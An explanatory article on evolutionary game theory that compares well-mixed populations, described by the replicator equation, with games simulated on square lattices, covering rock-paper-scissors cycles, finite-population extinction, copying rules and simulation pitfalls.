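# Evolutionary games on a lattice compared with well-mixed populations

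## Games, populations and the replicator equation

An evolutionary game is a mathematical model of a population whose members each follow a strategy and, when two of them meet, receive payoffs that depend on both strategies. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, because their users leave more offspring or because other members copy them. Members don't have to reason about the game, so the same mathematics can describe bacteria and people. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species so often settle contests by posturing and pushing instead of fighting to the death. Economists, ecologists and physicists have since adopted it.

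The outcome of an evolutionary game depends on who meets whom. The simplest assumption is a well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. The usual alternative is a square lattice, a grid with one player per site, where players interact only with their neighbours.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a well-mixed population can behave differently from one on a grid. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the population starts with 60 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. In a very large well-mixed population, paper does best at first and spreads. Scissors then spread because they beat paper, and rock spreads because it beats scissors. The population returns to exactly its starting shares and repeats the cycle indefinitely. If the same players are instead scattered over a large grid, and each plays and copies only its neighbours, the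 three shares level out near one third each, although individual sites keep changing from rock to paper to scissors. The well-mixed case has an exact theory, which is the baseline for studying games on a grid.

### From payoffs to an equation

In a payoff matrix, the entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j is the payoff to a player using strategy i against an opponent using strategy j. The strategy frequency xᵢ is the fraction of the population that uses strategy i. In a well-mixed population, a player meets a user of strategy j with probability xⱼ, so the expected payoff to a user of strategy i is πᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ. Biologists interpret πᵢ as fitness, meaning average reproductive success. The average payoff across the population is π̄ = Σᵢ xᵢπᵢ.

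Suppose first that strategies spread by reproduction. If nᵢ individuals use strategy i and each produces offspring of its own type at the rate πᵢ, then nᵢ grows at the per-head rate πᵢ while the population as a whole grows at the per-head rate π̄. The share xᵢ is the ratio of the two numbers, so its own growth rate is the difference:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978. In this equation, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

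Imitation also leads to the replicator equation. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) let each player occasionally compare payoffs with a randomly chosen player and, if that player earns more, copy their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow of players from strategy j to strategy i is then proportional to xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ), which is negative when j earns more. Summing over all j again gives xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄), up to a constant factor.

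The proportionality matters because, as Hofbauer and Sigmund show, if players always switch to a strategy with a higher payoff, however small the gain, a strategy grows when its payoff exceeds the population's median payoff rather than the mean, as in the replicator equation. Most grid models use another kind of rule, under which a player sometimes copies a neighbour with a lower payoff. A grid model and the replicator equation can therefore give different results because of the neighbourhoods or the copying rule, so a fair test of the neighbourhoods' effect has to hold the rule fixed.

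Adding the same number to every entry in one column of the payoff matrix does not change the replicator equation, because it raises πᵢ and π̄ equally. A strategy with frequency zero stays at zero, because nobody plays it and so nobody can reproduce or be copied. The equation also treats frequencies as continuous, which strictly requires an infinite population.

### Two strategies

With two strategies, A and B, four payoffs define the game. In the usual letters, R is what A earns against A, S what A earns against B, T what B earns against A, and P what B earns against B. If x is the frequency of A, the replicator equation becomes

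dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)]

The square bracket is A's lead in payoff over B. It averages the lead against an A-player, R − T, and the lead against a B-player, S − P. Setting it to zero gives the interior equilibrium, the mixture at which both strategies earn the same:

x̂ = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P)

This value lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when R − T and S − P have opposite signs. The signs sort the games into classes, represented here by three well-known games. In each example below, A is the cooperative strategy.

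| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R, S, T, P) | x̂ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 10, −5, 15, 0 | none | B takes over from any start |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 25, 10, 40, 0 | 0.40 | stable coexistence |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 4, 0, 3, 3 | 0.75 | depends on the start |

*Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2011) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give the other 15 dollars at a personal cost of 5. A player earns 5 dollars more by keeping the money, whatever the opponent does, so the replicator equation for the share x of givers reduces to dx/dt = −5x(1 − x). A population that starts with 90 percent givers has fewer than 6 percent after one unit of time. Over the same period, selection lowers the average payoff, which is 10x, from 9 dollars to about 0.6.

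In the snowdrift game, again with Sigmund's figures, both players receive 40 dollars if at least one of them puts up 30, and two contributors split the cost. Against a contributor, a free rider earns 40 and a contributor earns 25, but against a free rider, a contributor earns 10 and a free rider earns nothing. The rarer strategy therefore has the advantage, and the population settles at 40 percent contributors, where everybody earns 16. If everybody contributed, each would earn 25. The hawk-dove game, Maynard Smith and Price's model of animal contests, belongs to the same class. If the prize is worth G and an injury reduces the payoff by C, with C greater than G, the share of fighters settles at G/C.

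In the stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 3. Hunting stag is better only if more than three quarters of the others do it too, so stag hunters take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call the strategy that takes over from the wider range of starting shares risk dominant. Here that is hunting hare, even though hunting stag has a higher payoff once everyone does it. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can create the same kind of threshold. If pairs play Sigmund's version for ten rounds on average, and the only strategies are constant defection and tit for tat (cooperate first, then repeat the opponent's last move), tit for tat takes over from any share above 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

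The population cannot cycle in any of these games, because a single number, x, describes it and the equation gives one rate of change for each value of x. An oscillating x would pass through the same value while rising and while falling, so dx/dt would need two different signs at that value. Instead, x moves in one direction and settles at a rest point.

The argument relies on continuous time, since a population with separate generations can jump back and forth over its rest point. It also relies on x being the only variable. Two populations that play against each other have two variables even if each has only two strategies, and their frequencies can then cycle. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, by Szabó and Fáth, lists matching pennies, in which one side wins by matching and the other by mismatching, among the games that do this. A resource that the players use up could also be the second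 variable. A third strategy adds a variable too, because three frequencies that sum to one leave two free.

### Rock-paper-scissors in a mixed population

Rock-paper-scissors is an example of cyclic dominance, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. A win has payoff a, a loss −b and a tie 0, where a and b are positive. If x, y and z are the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors, the average payoff is az − by for rock, ax − bz for paper and ay − bx for scissors. These payoffs are equal at x = y = z = 1/3, which is the only equilibrium with all three strategies present.

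What happens around that point follows from one quantity, the product V = xyz. It is largest at the centre, where it equals 1/27, and it is zero whenever a strategy is missing. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, here the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average. The payoffs sum to a − b, and the average is (a − b)(xy + yz + zx). Hence

(dV/dt)/V = (a − b)[1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)]

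Because the frequencies sum to one, the square bracket equals half of (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)². This is positive everywhere except at the centre, so the outcome depends on the sign of a − b.

If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, V rises along every path and the population spirals in towards one third of each strategy. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, V falls and the population spirals out towards the edge, where one strategy or another is nearly absent. If the two are equal, the game is zero-sum, V stays constant, and the population follows a closed orbit. The intuition Claussen and Traulsen (2007) offer in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* is that when losses are heavy, avoiding them matters most, which is easiest when playing the same strategy as the majority, and when losses are light, it is better to win now and then,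 which favours the mixture.

Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem of the mathematician Christopher Zeeman for games in which the three wins and the three losses all differ. With ties set to zero, the interior point attracts if the product of the three wins is greater than the product of the three losses, and repels if it is smaller. Claussen and Traulsen report that field data on a lizard with three types of male mating behaviour point to the attracting case, while laboratory data on three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* point to the repelling case.

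The zero-sum case with a = b = 1 repays a closer look, starting from the 60, 20 and 20 percent of the opening example. Here V = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. At the outset rock earns z − y = 0, exactly the average, so its share stands still for an instant at its peak. Paper earns 0.4 and scissors −0.4, so paper grows and scissors shrink. Dobrinevski and Frey (2010), in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*, give the condition for the highest and lowest frequency u that any strategy reaches on an orbit: u(1 − u)² = 4V. For V = 0.024 the solutions in range are 0.6 and about 0.126. The population then passes through these states in order:

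| Moment | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock peaks | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Scissors bottom out | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.126 |
| Paper peaks | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Rock bottoms out | 0.126 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Scissors peak | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Paper bottoms out | 0.437 | 0.126 | 0.437 |

The product is 0.024 in every row. One circuit takes about 12 units of time. Circuits close to the centre take 2π√3, or about 10.9, and the period grows without limit towards the edge (Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy, 2026, *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics*). An orbit that starts with 90 percent rock and 5 percent each of paper and scissors takes about 18 units, and every strategy falls below 1 percent once per circuit.

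Each strategy's frequency nonetheless averages exactly one third over a full circuit. Rock's frequency ends the circuit where it began, so its growth rate z − y must average to zero, and paper and scissors must have equal average frequencies. The same argument applies to the other pairs. A long-run average of one third is therefore not evidence that a population has settled.

The cycling does not depend on the replicator equation's copying rule either. For zero-sum games with three strategies, Hofbauer and Sigmund report a conserved quantity under every rule in which the net flow between two strategies increases with the payoff difference and reverses when the difference does. The noisy rules common in grid models satisfy this condition in an infinite mixed population.

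When losses outweigh wins, the outward spiral approaches a heteroclinic cycle, a loop that runs along the edges from nearly all rock to nearly all paper to nearly all scissors. The population lingers near each corner, for longer each time. Near the rock corner, paper grows at the rate a, so a tiny share ε of paper takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/a to become common. Meanwhile, scissors shrink at the rate b, to a share of about ε^(b/a). Scissors start the next takeover from that smaller share, so each stay lasts b/a times as long as the one before. With wins of 0.55 and losses of 1, each stay is about 1.8 times as long as the last, and the running averages of the frequencies never settle.

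A limit cycle is a closed orbit of fixed amplitude that nearby paths converge to. Neither the closed orbits nor this loop is one, because the closed orbits keep whatever amplitude the starting point gave them and the outward spiral never stops slowing down. Hofbauer and Sigmund state as a general result that the replicator equation with three strategies and pairwise payoffs has no limit cycles, so getting one requires adding something to the model. *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle* (2023) adds encounters among three players, in which, for example, a rock that meets another rock and a scissors has to share the win. Sorin and colleagues let the total numbers of three competing species vary and give one species half the growth rate of the others. As competition gets stronger, the steady state gives way to a limit cycle through a Hopf bifurcation at a strength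 of 2.24. The limit cycle lasts only up to 2.38, where the heteroclinic cycle takes over.

Changing how players choose their strategies can also produce a limit cycle, or stop the cycling. Szabó and Fáth take the game with wins of 0.55 and losses of 1, for which the replicator equation produces the outward spiral. If players instead switch to the best reply to the current population, a limit cycle appears. If they make enough mistakes in choosing that reply, the frequencies settle at one third each. Since all of this happens without a lattice, steady frequencies on a lattice are evidence for an effect of space only if a well-mixed population with the same game and the same rule fails to settle.

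### Why finite populations lose strategies

Real populations are finite, so they do not stay on the closed orbits. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied the simplest case. Two individuals are drawn at random from a population of N, and if their strategies differ, the loser adopts the winner's. For very large N, the frequencies obey the zero-sum equation above. For finite N, chance moves the population between neighbouring orbits, and no orbit attracts it back. The state therefore drifts randomly until it reaches the edge, where at least one strategy is extinct.

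The walk also has a slight outward bias. Each encounter between unlike players adds 1/N to one of the factors in V = xyz and takes 1/N from another. The parts of the change that are proportional to 1/N cancel over the three kinds of encounter, as they must, since V is constant in an infinite population. The rest of the change in each encounter is a loss of 1/N² times the frequency of the third strategy. Dobrinevski and Frey find that V shrinks on average at the rate 3/N. Once a strategy has gone, one of the two survivors beats the other, and soon only one strategy is left. The population cannot leave this absorbing state without mutation or newcomers.

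Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that, starting from equal shares, the first extinction comes after about 0.62N units of time on average, which agrees well with their simulations of 100 to 500 individuals. A population of 1,000 would complete fewer than sixty circuits on average before the first extinction. The replicator equation remains a good guide for times much shorter than N but fails for longer ones. The problem also arises with other ways of drawing pairs. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated three update processes in zero-sum and other versions of the game, and under all three, chance drives frequencies away from the interior point in finite populations.

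Dobrinevski and Frey summarise how the expected time to extinction depends on the game's regime. It grows exponentially with N if the interior point attracts, in proportion to N (or a power of it) on closed orbits, and only logarithmically if the interior point repels, so that even a huge population delays extinction only slightly. In the exponential case, which also includes the snowdrift game, the strategies effectively coexist.

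The inward pull of an attracting centre outweighs outward drift only if the population is large enough. Claussen and Traulsen set the win to 1 and the loss to b, below 1, and calculated the required size by averaging over all possible compositions of the population. For one simple copying process, N must exceed 21/(w(1 − b)), where w measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. With b = 0.8 and w = 0.45, the threshold is about 233 individuals. At b = 1 the threshold is infinite, which is consistent with the closed orbits of the zero-sum game, where no increase in N can make the centre attracting.

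### Three things called equilibrium

In work on these models, "equilibrium" can refer to several situations that have little in common except that something stays constant. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching strategy alone, does not always show how the population will behave. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture is the only Nash equilibrium whether the population spirals towards it, circles it forever or spirals away from it.

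The strictest kind of stationary state on a grid is a frozen configuration, in which no player changes strategy under the copying rule. Frozen patterns are typical of rules without randomness, and they can be fragile. Szabó and Fáth describe models in which rare errors set off avalanches of changes that move the whole grid from one near-frozen pattern to another.

A statistically stationary state is a weaker condition, in which strategy frequencies stay constant apart from small fluctuations while individual sites keep changing. Rock-paper-scissors settles into such a state on a large grid. In a finite population without mutation, the state cannot last forever because chance eventually produces an absorbing state, but this can take longer than any period of interest.

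Both of those terms describe a population's current behaviour. An equilibrium is robust if most starting configurations lead to it and it survives small changes in the parameters. The snowdrift equilibrium of 40 percent contributors is robust in a large mixed population. The equilibrium of 75 percent stag hunters is not, because every path leads away from it. The centre of zero-sum rock-paper-scissors is not robust either. A population placed exactly there stays, and one placed nearby remains nearby, but no other starting point leads to it. If losses are even slightly larger than wins, the centre repels nearby populations.

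## How a game on a grid is simulated

In a well-mixed population, the strategy frequencies are enough to work out what is likely to happen next. On a grid, where each strategy sits also matters. Four cooperators in a block have better prospects than four scattered among defectors. A simulation therefore has to keep track of the strategy at every site, as the textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* explains. With two strategies, a grid of 100 × 100 sites has 2^10,000 possible configurations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Nobody can solve equations for all of them, so researchers play the game on a computer and measure the frequencies.

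### The standard algorithm

Most of these programs are Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to decide each event. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, describe the usual procedure. For a game between pairs of players on a square lattice, with the four nearest sites as neighbours (the von Neumann neighbourhood), it runs as follows:

1. Fill a lattice of L × L sites with strategies at random, and join opposite edges so that every player has four neighbours.
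2. Pick a player at random.
3. Let this player play the game once with each neighbour, and add up its payoffs.
4. Pick one of its neighbours at random, and add up that neighbour's payoffs against its own four neighbours.
5. Let the player copy the neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]).
6. Go back to step 2.

In some programs the neighbour copies the player instead. This makes no difference as long as everybody has the same number of neighbours.

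The formula in step 5 is the Fermi rule. A player copies a neighbour with probability one half if the two earn the same, and with a higher probability if the neighbour earns more. The parameter K, called the noise, sets how much the difference in payoff matters. As K approaches zero, players copy only neighbours who earn more. If K is very large, the probability of copying is close to one half whatever the payoffs. Perc and colleagues attribute the copying of worse-paid neighbours to mistakes, imperfect information or outside influences.

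Time is usually measured in Monte Carlo steps, each made up of L² rounds of steps 2 to 5, so that each player gets on average one chance to change strategy. Because players are picked at random, about 37 percent get no chance in a given Monte Carlo step and about 26 percent get two or more.

### One update in numbers

In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke set the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with a single number, b, which is greater than 1. A defector earns b from each cooperator it meets, a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Each player also plays against itself, which gives every cooperator an extra 1.

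Suppose the program picks the cooperator at the left-hand end of the pair in step 2 and the defector in step 4. The cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it earns 3 + 1 = 4. The defector also has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. The cooperator earns 0.2 less, so with K = 0.1 it copies the defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. With K = 0.5, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.60.

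If the cooperator does copy, three defectors stand in a row. The new one earns 4.2, but the middle one has only two cooperating neighbours left, so its payoff drops to 2.8. The cooperators directly above and below it still earn 4. If the program now compares one of these cooperators with the middle defector, the cooperator's payoff is 1.2 higher. It copies the defector about 6 times in a million when K = 0.1 and 8 percent of the time when K = 0.5. A higher K therefore reduces the effect of small payoff differences and makes players much more likely to copy a neighbour that earns far less.

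The Fermi rule depends only on the ratio of the payoffs to K, so a value of K means little without the scale of the payoffs. A K of 0.025 in a program that averages payoffs over four neighbours has the same effect as a K of 0.1 in one that adds them up.

### Other copying rules

In *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) describe several alternatives to the Fermi rule. Under unconditional imitation, which involves no chance, a player adopts the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more than the player does. Proportional imitation is the copying rule that leads to the replicator equation in a well-mixed population, except that each player compares itself with a random neighbour. If the neighbour earns more, the player copies it with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs divided by a constant large enough to keep the probability from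 exceeding 1.

Death-birth updating comes from models in which individuals die and their neighbours' offspring compete for the vacant site. In the version Roca and colleagues use, the player's own strategy competes too, and each strategy wins with a probability proportional to the payoffs of its users. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the program first adds a constant to the payoffs if any are below zero.

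The rules can affect the same configuration very differently. The table applies them to the two defectors in the field of cooperators, before anyone has switched. Its two middle columns give the chance that the cooperator at the left-hand end, or the defector next to it, changes strategy on its turn, accounting for all possible choices of neighbour. For proportional imitation, the constant is 5.6, the payoff of a defector with four cooperating neighbours.

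| Rule | Cooperator turns defector | Defector turns cooperator | Result in a large mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, K = 0.1 | 22% | 9% | same rest points as the replicator equation for two strategies, different speed |
| Fermi, K = 0.5 | 15% | 30% | as for K = 0.1 |
| Unconditional imitation | 0 | 0 | everyone adopts the better-paid strategy |
| Proportional imitation | 0.9% | 0 | replicator equation |
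| Death-birth | 18% | 59% | same paths as the replicator equation, different speed |

Under unconditional imitation, the cooperator keeps cooperating because its three cooperating neighbours earn 5 each, more than the defector. Under death-birth updating, the defector often switches because three of its four neighbours cooperate and all the payoffs are similar. Even within the Fermi rule, which change is more likely depends on K.

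The last column follows from the net flow between strategies. Under proportional imitation, this flow is proportional to the difference in payoff. Under the Fermi rule, it is the difference between two copying probabilities, and this difference equals tanh(Δ/2K) for a payoff lead Δ. The flow is then nearly proportional to Δ only if Δ is small compared with K. With two strategies, the rest points are the same at any K, since the flow stops only if the payoffs are equal or a strategy is missing. With three strategies, the paths can also vary with K. Death-birth updating gives the replicator equation divided by the average payoff, which changes the speed along a path but not the path itself.

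Unconditional imitation can eliminate a stable mixture of contributors and free riders even without a grid, because everyone in a well-mixed population copies the best-paid player. In a snowdrift game, for example, the stable mixture might be 40 percent contributors. If the population starts with 30 percent, contributors earn more than free riders, so the free riders disappear. If it starts with 50 percent, free riders earn more, so the contributors disappear.

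Roca and colleagues point out that comparing a grid simulation with the replicator equation isolates the effect of space only if the players on the grid use proportional imitation. For any other update rule, the baseline should be a well-mixed population that follows the same rule.

In some models, players don't copy each other. Under a best-response rule, a player may instead switch to the strategy that would earn it the most against its neighbours' current strategies. Perc and colleagues describe a noisy version, the logit rule, which applies the Fermi formula to a player's own payoff before and after a possible switch. Under either rule, a strategy can reappear where nobody was using it, which can't happen through copying alone.

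### Models with several kinds of event

In the standard algorithm, only one kind of event can happen, a chance to copy. Ecological models often have more. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, individuals kill neighbours that they beat, reproduce into empty sites next to them, and swap places with their neighbours, all at different rates. The physicist Daniel Gillespie published a method in the 1970s for simulating chemical reactions with different rates, and it works for games too:

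1. List every event that is possible in the present configuration, and add up their rates to get the total rate R. A rate is the expected number of occurrences per unit of time.
2. Draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/R. In practice, this means drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(u)/R.
3. Choose one event at random, with a probability equal to its rate divided by R.
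4. Carry it out, move the clock forward by the waiting time, and correct the list around the sites that have changed. Then go back to step 2.

A lattice of 100 × 100 sites has 20,000 pairs of neighbours. Suppose one individual beats the other in 4,000 pairs, and another 2,000 pairs consist of an individual and an empty site. If killing and reproduction each have a rate of 1 and every pair swaps places at a rate of 0.5, the total rate R is 4,000 + 2,000 + 10,000 = 16,000. The next event comes after 1/16,000 of a time unit on average. The probability that it is a killing is 25 percent, a birth 12.5 percent and a swap 62.5 percent.

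Keeping the list up to date takes computing time. To avoid this, many programs pick a random pair and a random kind of event, again in proportion to the rates, and do nothing if the event is impossible for that pair. The results have the same statistics as long as the clock also moves forward after failed attempts. Here each attempt advances the clock by 1/50,000 of a time unit, and about a third of attempts succeed.

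The standard algorithm is a special case in which every player gets chances to copy at rate 1. It advances time by a fixed 1/L² per attempt instead of drawing a random waiting time. On a lattice of this size, random waiting times would change the length of a Monte Carlo step by only about 1 percent.

### Updating together or in turn

In the standard algorithm, players update one at a time in random order, so each responds to the changes others have just made. Under synchronous updating, the program calculates every player's payoff and next strategy from the current configuration, then updates all the players at once. Szabó and Fáth consider synchronous updating suitable for populations with distinct generations, or where the seasons synchronise reproduction.

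The best-known early spatial games, which Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992, were synchronous. Players used unconditional imitation in the prisoner's dilemma with the single parameter b, and each had as neighbours the players on the eight surrounding sites (the Moore neighbourhood). Cooperators and defectors persisted together in constantly changing patterns.

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that synchronous updating might be responsible for these patterns. Few natural or social systems have a global clock that makes everybody act at the same moment. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid. With synchronous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May after 217 generations. They then kept the game, the copying rule and the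 starting configuration, but let at most one player update at a time. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting.

Huberman and Glance also considered a possible defence of synchronous updating, that in real life people often act on outdated information. When players updated one at a time but used old scores, more cooperation survived with longer delays. However, they argued that such a system still need not behave like a synchronous one.

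Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations that varied both the timing and the randomness of the copying rule, and their main finding still held. According to Szabó and Tőke, randomness makes the dynamics simpler, but cooperators and defectors can still coexist.

The effect of update timing depends on b. The symmetrical patterns occur for b between 1.8 and 2, where cooperators advance along straight borders and defectors advance along irregular ones. Random updating quickly makes straight borders irregular, so cooperators lose their only way to expand. At lower values of b, cooperators don't depend on straight borders and can survive random updating, though over a narrower range of b than in the synchronous game. With Moore neighbourhoods and the Fermi rule, Szabó and Tőke found that cooperators died out before b reached 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried.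 Huberman and Glance were right about the patterns, but they could not show from one setting that space never helps cooperators.

The timing of updates can even reverse the effect of space. In one example on EvoLudo, a website of interactive evolutionary game simulations, each player in a snowdrift game has its own probability of cooperating. When all players update simultaneously, those on a grid cooperate about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent in a well-mixed population under the same conditions. When players update at different times, the grid promotes cooperation instead.

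### Why deterministic grids repeat themselves

If updating is synchronous and the copying rule is deterministic, each configuration has exactly one successor. A finite grid has a finite number of configurations, so one must eventually recur, and the grid then repeats the same sequence forever. If the recurring configuration is its own successor, the grid is frozen; otherwise it cycles through two or more configurations.

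*Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2022) proves this for unconditional imitation on any finite network and for a large class of games. The exceptions are isolated payoff values at which players with different strategies can tie for the highest payoff, so the rule does not determine whom to copy. Nowak and May's game has 13 such values of b between 1 and 2. On a 4 × 4 grid, all 65,536 configurations lead to full cooperation, full defection or one of four cycles.

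The proof gives no useful limit on how long a grid can take to reach a cycle. With b = 1.751, Wu and colleagues found that even a 400 × 400 grid reached one within a few thousand generations. With b = 1.951, a grid of just 30 × 30 generally took millions or tens of millions. They also continued the simulation that starts with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid, and it entered its final cycle after 1,016,833,950 generations. By then only 16 groups of six cooperators were left, rotating among defectors with a period of four generations. Cooperators made up about 1 percent of the population, compared with the roughly 32 percent that Nowak and May had estimated from the large symmetrical patterns.

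The 32 percent therefore describes a very long transient state. The eventual cycle may not matter for natural populations, because none would follow fixed rules without error for a billion generations, and one error is enough to break a cycle. With a random copying rule, a configuration can have many successors, so the history need not repeat when a configuration recurs.

Even when a grid settles into a cycle, its length may depend little on the game. Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Symmetry-resolved periods in a cyclic-dominance automaton*, studied a synchronous model of cyclic dominance with three states and no payoffs. A site changes to the state that beats its own if at least three of its eight neighbours have that state.

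On a grid of 9 × 9 sites with opposite edges joined, one of the cycles is built around a pair of spirals that turn in opposite directions. Every 8 steps, the whole pattern reappears two sites further along, with each state replaced by the one that beats it. After 24 steps, the states are back in their original roles and the number of sites in each state repeats, but the pattern has moved six sites. It returns to its starting position after 72 steps, when it has travelled twice around the grid.

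The 8 and the 24 are properties of the pattern, and Muñoz and Nuño found them on every square grid they tried from 9 × 9 to 40 × 40. The 72 comes from the size of the grid. On larger grids, the pattern usually either stays in place or moves by one site per round. If it moves, the full configuration repeats after 264 steps on a grid of side 11, 96 on one of side 12, and 960 on one of side 40. On a 9 × 12 rectangle, the period is 48, which occurs on none of the square grids. Someone who recorded only the period of the full configuration would seem to find a new kind of behaviour at nearly every grid size.

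Grid size also affects how often cycles occur. From random starts, 95 percent of runs on the 9 × 9 grid ended in a configuration that no longer changed, compared with 16 percent on a 30 × 30 grid and under 5 percent on a 40 × 40 grid. Someone who simulated only small grids could therefore wrongly conclude that this model nearly always stops changing.

### Waiting times, lattice sizes and starting states

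With random updating, researchers usually aim to measure the strategy frequencies once they are statistically stationary. They discard the first part of each run, the relaxation time, because it still reflects the starting configuration. Perc and colleagues report relaxation times of 1,000 to a million Monte Carlo steps. One way to check that a run has relaxed is to start one run with 10 percent cooperators and another with 90 percent, and wait until the share of cooperators is the same in both. If that never happens, either the runs are too short or the game has more than one stable outcome.

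After relaxation, the program averages the frequencies over a sampling period. This period also needs to be long, because successive configurations resemble each other. If the frequencies stay correlated for about 50 steps, 10,000 steps contain only about 100 independent measurements.

The lattice has to be much larger than the correlation length, the distance beyond which the strategies of two sites are nearly independent. Near a transition, a parameter value at which a strategy disappears or one outcome replaces another, this distance grows and changes become slower. A strategy can then die out by chance on a small lattice even though it would survive on a larger one. Szabó and Tőke used lattices with sides of 200 to 1,000 sites and needed the large ones where cooperators or defectors were about to vanish. Perc and colleagues give a range of 400 to 7,200 sites per side. A million Monte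 Carlo steps on the largest of these lattices would take about 5 × 10¹³ elementary updates.

Extinction depends partly on chance, so one run cannot show how likely an outcome is. *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) describes an extreme case. Players in groups of five can contribute to a common pool, which grows and is then shared. There are eight strategies, including unconditional cooperators, defectors, and players who contribute only if there are few enough defectors in the group. For some payoffs, the game can end in either of two ways. Defectors can coexist with players who tolerate one defector, or these players and stricter ones, who tolerate none, can together eliminate the defectors.

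Szolnoki and Perc repeated each simulation 500 to 1,000 times from random starts. With certain payoffs, the outcome without defectors never occurred on 500 × 500 sites and always occurred on 6,000 × 6,000. This happens because the strict players usually die out before the unconditional cooperators on small lattices, so the alliance cannot form, while on large lattices the cooperators die out first.

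A prepared starting state can reveal such an outcome without a huge lattice. Szolnoki and Perc ran a 200 × 200 lattice until only defectors and tolerant players were left, then inserted small patches of three strategies that had died out. The strict players spread alongside the tolerant ones, and the defectors disappeared.

To compare two possible outcomes more systematically, they divided a lattice into halves and filled each half with the strategies from one outcome. For the first 20,000 steps, players could not copy strategies across the border, so each half reached its own stationary state. They then opened the border and watched which side expanded. In one contest, a set of three strategies beat a set of four when the pool multiplied contributions by 2.80, but lost at 2.81. Both sets were stable on their own at both values, so a random start on a small lattice could easily have produced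 the wrong winner.

Szolnoki and Perc reject the criticism that outcomes requiring millions of players are irrelevant to smaller populations. They argue that an alliance, once formed, can survive in a small population too, and that the right starting conditions will arise somewhere sooner or later. This is a good argument about which outcome is most stable, but a small lattice better predicts what a small population will do from a random start.

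Comparisons with mixed populations can easily mislead if the copying rule also changes. In the same study, repeated runs of the mixed version sometimes had different outcomes from one another, even with 10 million players and equal starting shares, whereas a large enough lattice always gave the same result. But players on the lattice followed the Fermi rule with K = 0.5, while those in the mixed population never copied anyone who earned less. The difference may be due to space, the copying rule or both.

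### Telling an oscillation from noise

Strategy frequencies on a finite lattice always fluctuate, and a short record of random fluctuations can look like a cycle. Running the simulation on a larger lattice helps distinguish the two. Regions further apart than the correlation length fluctuate almost independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel in the total. Doubling the lattice's side length L quadruples the number of independent regions and halves the standard deviation of the frequency, which is therefore proportional to 1/L. In a real oscillation of the whole population, distant regions rise and fall together, so the oscillation does not shrink as the lattice grows.

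Perc and colleagues distinguish ordinary noise from a real oscillation by multiplying the variance of the frequency by L². For noise, this product does not depend on the size of the lattice, but for a real oscillation it grows with the number of sites. The table compares made-up noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on the smallest lattice, with an oscillation in which a frequency rises 0.1 above its average and falls 0.1 below it.

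| Side of lattice, L | Noise: standard deviation | Noise: variance × L² | Oscillation: standard deviation | Oscillation: variance × L² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 4 | 0.071 | 50 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.071 | 800 |
| 1,600 | 0.00125 | 4 | 0.071 | 12,800 |

The test works only if the lattices are much larger than the correlation length. Szolnoki and Perc found large fluctuations on a lattice of 4,800 × 4,800 sites, where they would normally expect a smooth line. The fluctuations grew as the payoffs approached a transition at which four coexisting strategies gave way to another outcome, although none of the four was rare. Someone comparing only smaller lattices might have mistaken these fluctuations for a regular oscillation.

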